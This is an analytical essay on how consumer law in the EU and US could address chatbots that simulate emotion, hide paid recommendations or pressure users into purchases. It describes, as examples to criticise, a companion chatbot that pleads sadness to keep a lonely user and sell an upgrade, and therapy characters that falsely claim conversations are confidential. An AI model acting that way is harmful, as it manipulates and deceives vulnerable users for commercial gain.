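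Suppose a shop's chatbot writes "I'm sorry your parcel is late" and then arranges a refund. The apology simulates regret, but most customers will read it as a courtesy, as they would from an employee following a script. It doesn't mislead them in a way that affects what they do, yet the council's rule would still count it as manipulation. A chatbot would be manipulating the customer if it sent a string of sorrowful messages to make them feel too guilty to ask for the refund.

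When a video game character weeps over a dead brother, nobody is exploiting a false impression, because the player has chosen the story and wants to be moved by it. But a designer could exploit one by making the same character weep until the player buys a magic potion with real money.

A companion chatbot that pleads for a purchase is the clearest case of manipulation. If it tells a lonely user that it will be miserable unless they buy the premium version, it is offering its distress instead of a reason to buy. Participants' polite replies to Jessie, the experimental companion, suggest that users may find it hard to refuse even when they know the distress is simulated. The plea exploits a weakness even if it creates no false belief.

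The council's claim is therefore too broad. Simulated emotion becomes manipulative when a company uses it to get something the user would otherwise have refused to give. A claim limited to such cases would still cover much of what worried the council about Replika.

Claypool distinguishes low-risk from high-risk design by comparing what a feature adds with how much it deceives. A satnav that reads directions aloud is low-risk because its human-like voice lets drivers keep their eyes on the road and misleads nobody about what the device can do. High-risk design adds little or nothing to a product's usefulness and leads people to credit the product with human qualities that a company can exploit.

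This test is better because it allows the apology and the satnav, but it is harder to apply to a feature that both helps and misleads. A voice is useful in a self-driving car for the same reason it is in a satnav, yet in the 2014 study it also made people trust the car more than its abilities justified. The test also leaves open whether pleasure counts as usefulness. If it doesn't, nearly every companion and many game characters are high-risk, but if it does, a company can defend almost any charming feature by saying customers enjoy it.

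### Limits on "I", emojis and displays of emotion

The Norwegian Consumer Council objected to companies releasing models without restrictions on their ability to imitate human behaviour. It singled out emojis, first-person writing and simulated feelings as features that encourage people to see a chatbot as human. Public Citizen turned similar concerns into ten proposed policies, which Claypool set out in 2023:

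1. Ban "counterfeit humans" in commercial transactions, online and offline.
2. Restrict deceptive human-like techniques, including avatars, the word "I", emojis and other expressions of emotion.
3. Ban human-like AI from marketing to people under 18, targeting them or collecting their data.
4. Require prominent, repeated reminders that the user is dealing with an AI that cannot feel or understand, and make systems built to persuade disclose their aims.
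5. Ban AI from exploiting psychological vulnerabilities to increase engagement.
6. Make companies with large audiences report how much people use their chatbots.
7. Require high standards of data security and give users control over sensitive information.
8. Require safety tests before the release of any AI that simulates a social relationship.
9. Apply special scrutiny to health-related AI with human-like features.
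10. Impose severe penalties, up to a ban on developing and deploying AI.

One objection to the second policy is that human-like features make tools easier and more pleasant to use. Claypool partly agrees, saying that instructing a computer in ordinary language has "tremendous potential benefits" and that ordinary language already makes a machine seem human. Claypool suggests replacing "I understand" with a sentence explaining that the system generates text but doesn't understand the user's prompts or its own output, but admits that this is clunky. Some users also want chatbots to have a personality. When Microsoft made its Bing chatbot less emotional, users complained that the company had "lobotomized" it.

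Restricting chatbots' use of "I" might also achieve little. A travel assistant that writes "three flights found" instead of "I found three flights" can push the most expensive one just as easily. The most effective reply in the goodbye experiment only promised something more to read, without emoji or declarations of feeling. The fourth policy has a little more support, because disclosing the intent to persuade helped in the British experiment.

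Public Citizen's model state law, which Claypool published with the 2026 report, would bar deployers from offering minors chatbots that suggest they have emotions or desires, or that try to build an emotional relationship. It exempts "generic social formalities", so a chatbot could still apologise for a late parcel, and it does not list the word "I" as a forbidden feature. It also covers chatbots that offer greater intimacy in return for payment or engagement, which is close to the business model the Norwegian council criticised in Replika.

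Minors could not use products designed as companions, except for certain therapeutic chatbots. The rule on human-like features also applies to general chatbots, which closes a loophole. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), the distinction between "AI companions" and other chatbots that people use for companionship is not meaningful for policy.

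The model law would not stop a company from selling intimacy to a lonely adult. Claypool says that vulnerable adults also need protection, but an outright ban would be harder to justify for adults, who can reasonably want a companion and know what they are buying. As a compromise, Joshi and colleagues suggest that companies leave role-play and simulated emotion off until a user asks for them. This would keep the features available to people who enjoy them without imposing them on people who only want help with a form.

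Turning a chatbot's emotions off by default would do less for the people most at risk, since lonely people have the strongest reason to switch them on. For them, the Center's recommendation that companies not use emotional attachment to drive purchases matters more. A companion chatbot could still say that it missed its user, as long as the message did not include a sales offer.

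## What consumer law can do and what regulators have done

The consumer groups thought regulators could act under existing laws. In June 2023 BEUC's Ursula Pachl argued that safety, data protection and consumer laws apply to all products and services, "be they AI-powered or not". The Norwegian Consumer Council wanted enforcement agencies to work together when a chatbot raised problems under several laws.

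The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the most important of these laws for hidden advertising and emotional selling. It covers dealings between businesses and consumers, whatever technology the business uses. It also applies in Norway, through the European Economic Area, and to foreign companies that target consumers in the EU.

### Four ways a practice can be unfair

The directive's blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances includes paid promotion disguised as editorial content and search results that conceal paid placement. A paid recommendation in a chatbot's answer resembles both, but a court would have to decide whether the answer counts as editorial content or a search result.

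A practice that is not on the blacklist can still be misleading if a trader gives false information or leaves out something consumers need to know. For this reason, the Norwegian Consumer Council thought Microsoft had to label the advertisements in its Bing chatbot distinctly. It added that a shopping assistant could mislead people into buying a product by describing it inaccurately.

Aggressive practices involve harassment, coercion or undue influence (using a position of power to pressure a consumer). A general clause also covers conduct that falls short of professional diligence, the care and honesty people can reasonably expect from a trader. The council hoped authorities would use this clause to demand "fairness by design", which would require companies to build fair services rather than just disclose what was unfair about them.

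All of these rules except the blacklist require an effect on consumers' economic choices. For misleading and aggressive practices, the test is whether the conduct is likely to make an average consumer take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. Such decisions include buying something, entering a shop or putting an item in an online basket.

### A sad chatbot and a paid upgrade

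Suppose someone who has recently divorced talks to a companion chatbot most evenings. One night they say goodbye, the chatbot replies that it gets sad when it is alone, and they stay for another twenty minutes. The chatbot then says the two of them could be closer if the user bought the premium version for €10 a month, and the user pays.

The payment is clearly a transactional decision, so an authority would have to show that the company used unfair means to cause it. The rules on aggressive practices fit best. They let an authority consider the timing and persistence of the pressure, and whether the company knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. The Norwegian Consumer Council thought that persistent messages aimed at a user's known weaknesses could be aggressive, and gave chatbots that simulate romance as a likely example.

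The company could reply that the user knew the chatbot was software, could have closed the app and wanted the premium features. That defense might succeed if the chatbot had made only one mild remark. A court would also have to decide whether the company "knew" about the divorce when the user had mentioned it in a chat that no employee had read.

The sadness would be harder to call misleading, since the average user of an app sold as an AI companion probably does not believe that it suffers. A false statement about the service is much easier to challenge. The Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* describes tests in which five therapy characters on Character.AI all insisted that conversations were confidential, although the company's terms allowed it to share data with third parties. If European users received the same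 assurance, an authority could challenge it without settling whether simulated feelings deceive anyone.

The blacklist bans telling consumers that a trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy. It does not mention software that appears unhappy, and the ban does not literally apply to a chatbot, which has no livelihood. But it shows that lawmakers had already rejected one form of guilt as a sales tactic. Another item on the blacklist would forbid the chatbot to urge a child directly to buy the upgrade.

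It is less clear whether the law covers the twenty minutes before the offer. Under the European Commission's guidance of December 2021, continuing to use a service by browsing or scrolling is a transactional decision. On that reading, the plea could be unlawful even if the user never bought anything. But the guidance does not bind courts, and the Norwegian Consumer Council conceded that the directive's usefulness against practices that extract attention "is not yet certain".

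An authority could avoid some of this uncertainty by treating the plea and the offer as a single practice. This approach is convincing when the offer follows the plea within seconds, but much less so if the chatbot pleads every night for a month and the user later finds an upgrade button in the settings. An app that earns money from advertising may never ask the user to buy anything. The experiments on companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues measured extra time and messages, so their evidence is strongest where it is least clear that the directive applies.

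### The Federal Trade Commission and "The Luring Test"

In the United States, Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

This law does not use the European test of a transactional decision, but the sad chatbot still would not be an easy case. Twenty lost minutes may not be a substantial injury, and the company would again argue that the user could have left. The purchases would be easier to challenge, because small losses can add up to a substantial injury when many people suffer them.

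The Norwegian Consumer Council noted that the FTC, unlike European consumer authorities, can write rules against specific deceptive practices. The FTC had also made companies delete models built on data collected in breach of consumers' rights, which is a stronger deterrent than a modest fine.

In May 2023 the FTC came close to adopting the groups' argument. In *The Luring Test*, a post on the agency's business blog, Michael Atleson warned companies against using generative AI to steer people into harmful decisions. He wrote that such tools could exploit "unearned human trust" and that people should know when a chatbot directs them to a product because of a commercial relationship. The post therefore covered both hidden advertising and the use of human-like design to sell.

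Companies can no longer rely on the post as current guidance. In March 2025 the FTC removed four years' worth of business guidance posts from its website, according to Common Dreams, which cited Wired. Copies are still available elsewhere. The post was only an FTC attorney's advice, and its removal did not change Section 5, but it took away the agency's plainest warning to businesses about commercial steering.

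The FTC addressed the steering of chatbots again in July 2026, with a different purpose. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may deceive consumers if it alters a chatbot's output contrary to their reasonable expectations. In the agency's announcement, chairman Andrew Ferguson spoke of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends" and did not mention advertising.

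The proposal's reasoning could still apply to advertising. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that the proposal concerns undisclosed "ideological or other objectives". Someone who asks a chatbot for the best coffee machine expects it to look for the best one, and a secret instruction to favour a partner's machine would defeat that expectation. The proposal treats honest mistakes differently from deliberate steering, and it would not let a company hide its disclosure in the terms of service.

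However, a prominent disclosure could protect the company even if it changed customers' choices as little as the labels in the book experiment did. The digital rights group EFF (2026) also criticised the FTC's standard of consumer expectations as "ill-defined". The standard is hard to apply to general chatbots because people may disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

### What followed the calls of 2023

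Authorities and lawmakers have been busy since 2023, but mostly with other harms. The main measures stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Measure | Status | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Italian privacy case against Replika | €5 million fine | Privacy and age checks |
| Italian consumer case against DeepSeek | Closed after the company made commitments | Warnings about false answers |
| FTC study of companion chatbots | Orders sent to seven companies in September 2025 | Children's safety, with questions about revenue |
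| AI Act ban on manipulation | Applies since 2 February 2025 | Manipulation that causes significant harm |
| AI Act duty to disclose AI | Applies since 2 August 2026 | Mistaking a chatbot for a person |
| US state chatbot laws | Passed in 16 states by the end of July 2026 | Emotional harm, self-harm and minors |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed on 17 September 2026 | Children's emotional dependence |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed on 11 November 2026 | Unfair commercial practices, including manipulation |

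No consumer authority appears to have penalised a company for using a chatbot to steer purchases. In 2025 the Italian competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly that its chatbot could invent information. This supports the groups' claim that existing law covers chatbots, but the case concerned warnings about errors, not attempts to influence what users buy.

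The Replika case shows how far privacy law can substitute for consumer law. The Italian data protection authority first acted against the app in February 2023, before BEUC's first call, so the campaign cannot have prompted it. The later fine concerned Replika's handling of personal data. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, identifies age verification as the most immediate test for similar companies, but an app could pass that test and still use emotional appeals to sell upgrades to lonely adults.

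American investigations came somewhat closer to addressing commercial manipulation. In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI over its data security and false statements about people. The Center for AI and Digital Policy had filed a complaint in March asking for an investigation, but the FTC has not said that the complaint led to this one. In its 2025 study of companion chatbots, the FTC asked Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI how they make money from users' engagement, along with many questions about children. The FTC can use such a study to gather evidence, but the study is not an accusation that the companies broke the law.

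State laws have a similar emphasis. According to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, more than 30 states saw almost 100 chatbot bills introduced in 2026. The new laws overwhelmingly address emotional and relational harms, and ten contain specific provisions for minors. California's earlier law on companion chatbots, SB 243, lets people sue without waiting for a regulator, which could make enforcement faster. But its main duties concern disclosure, suicidal users and minors, not sales tactics.

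In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued leading AI companies under California's laws on unfair business practices. Their aim, however, was to halt frontier AI development, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026).

In the EU, the AI Act now prohibits some manipulative techniques, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A companion that led someone to spend their savings might meet that threshold, but a €10 upgrade probably would not. The duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI would have stopped the property company's chatbot from telling customers "I'm real!", but it would not have stopped the companion in the example. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the Act's obligations for chatbots as minimal.

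An amendment that took effect in July 2026 left the dates for both rules unchanged. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The groups were therefore right to warn in 2023 that waiting for the Act would leave consumers without its protection for years.

The proposed KIDS Act would go further for children, though it would not protect the divorced adult in the example. Providers of AI companions that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The duty would also cover general chatbots. Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a harm that may appear only after months of use.

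### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The Digital Fairness Act is the measure closest to the groups' case against commercial manipulation. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says that the directive's framework predates the "data and attention economy", and that a review of consumer law found gaps and legal uncertainties.

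According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the draft states that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. That clause would largely settle the doubt about the twenty minutes. An authority could then challenge the plea without connecting it to the upgrade, but it would still have to prove that the plea was unfair and likely to keep people in the conversation.

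The proposal would also ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the ban would cover every trader with an online interface, whereas a similar ban in the EU's Digital Services Act covers only online platforms. The Commission could add new design tricks to the blacklist without a full legislative process and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some large cross-border infringements.

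The draft restricts surveillance advertising less than the groups wanted. It would forbid advertising based on profiles when a trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or when the trader uses sensitive data such as health information. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found that the article on advertising omits it. A chatbot company might therefore still choose advertisements for adults based on what they have said about being lonely or short of money.

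Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, has taken a position on the proposal. It would apply twelve months after entering into force, so the directive will remain the main law for some time.

The campaign's influence on the proposal is hard to establish. In 2023 the Norwegian Consumer Council urged the Commission to use its review of consumer law to address the directive's weaknesses, and the proposal came from that review. But the review was already under way, and it also covered influencers, subscriptions and video games. The link is more direct in Denmark, where a question in the parliament's digital committee in 2023–24 concerned the recommendations in *Ghost in the machine*. The Norwegian Consumer Council's slides are among the papers filed with the question. This shows that the report reached lawmakers, but not that they changed any rules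 because of it.

### Whether better enforcement would be enough

Apple, Google, TikTok and other technology companies argue that Europe does not need another law because existing rules already address the harms, as they told the Commission (Goutbeek, 2025, *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*). The law firm A&L Goodbody similarly points out that recent consumer reforms are still being put into practice while cross-border investigations and class actions are increasing.

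This resembles the groups' own 2023 claim, and it is partly right. Authorities do not need a new law to pursue an unlabelled advertisement or a false promise of confidentiality. If they don't pursue such cases, more rules may achieve little. The Norwegian Consumer Council therefore asked for more staff, technical experts and powers to order a company to withdraw a harmful system.

The groups wanted authorities to enforce existing law while lawmakers filled its gaps. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (March 2026), BEUC asked the EU to update the "core concepts" of consumer law. The uncertainty over attention justifies at least one change. A court could resolve the uncertainty by endorsing the Commission's guidance, but someone would first have to bring a suitable case, and companies could keep designing chatbots to take advantage of it in the meantime.

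New rules could also burden useful products. A language-tutoring chatbot that tells a student it missed them may only be encouraging practice, but a cautious company might remove the message rather than defend it against a claim of manipulation. Twelve months is also a short time for businesses to redesign their interfaces, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. JCOTS acknowledges that there is little evidence of particular design features causing emotional harm across the population, and that legislators would be adopting untested solutions. It still recommends legislation because some users have suffered extreme harm, but that reason is a weaker argument for rules about sales.

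The Norwegian Consumer Council proposed limiting the burden by making restrictions depend on a chatbot's purpose and users. It suggested that regulators might have to approve certain uses of a model before release, such as those that could exploit children or other vulnerable consumers. Requiring approval could prevent harm instead of punishing it afterwards with a fine. For a companion app, a regulator could simulate hundreds of goodbyes, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and refuse approval if the chatbot pressed users to stay or pay.

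Pre-approval would be costly for small companies, though, and a developer can change a model the day after it passes. The council's demand for continued monitoring after release would help with the second problem. Applying either measure to every shopping chatbot would be excessive, since most of the risks that justify these measures come from products that build a relationship with the user.

The council rejected voluntary codes as a substitute, arguing that they tend towards the weakest standards that all participants will accept and lack enforcement and independent oversight. It also objected to the Commission's plan to negotiate a code with industry while helping to negotiate the AI Act, because this would give companies another chance to influence the law. JCOTS reached a similar conclusion from the history of social media, where it found voluntary commitments largely ineffective.

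Voluntary promises can still be useful when a regulator is willing to enforce them. If OpenAI's assurance that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers proved false, it could be misleading under European law and deceptive under American law. But OpenAI could withdraw the assurance before changing its practice.
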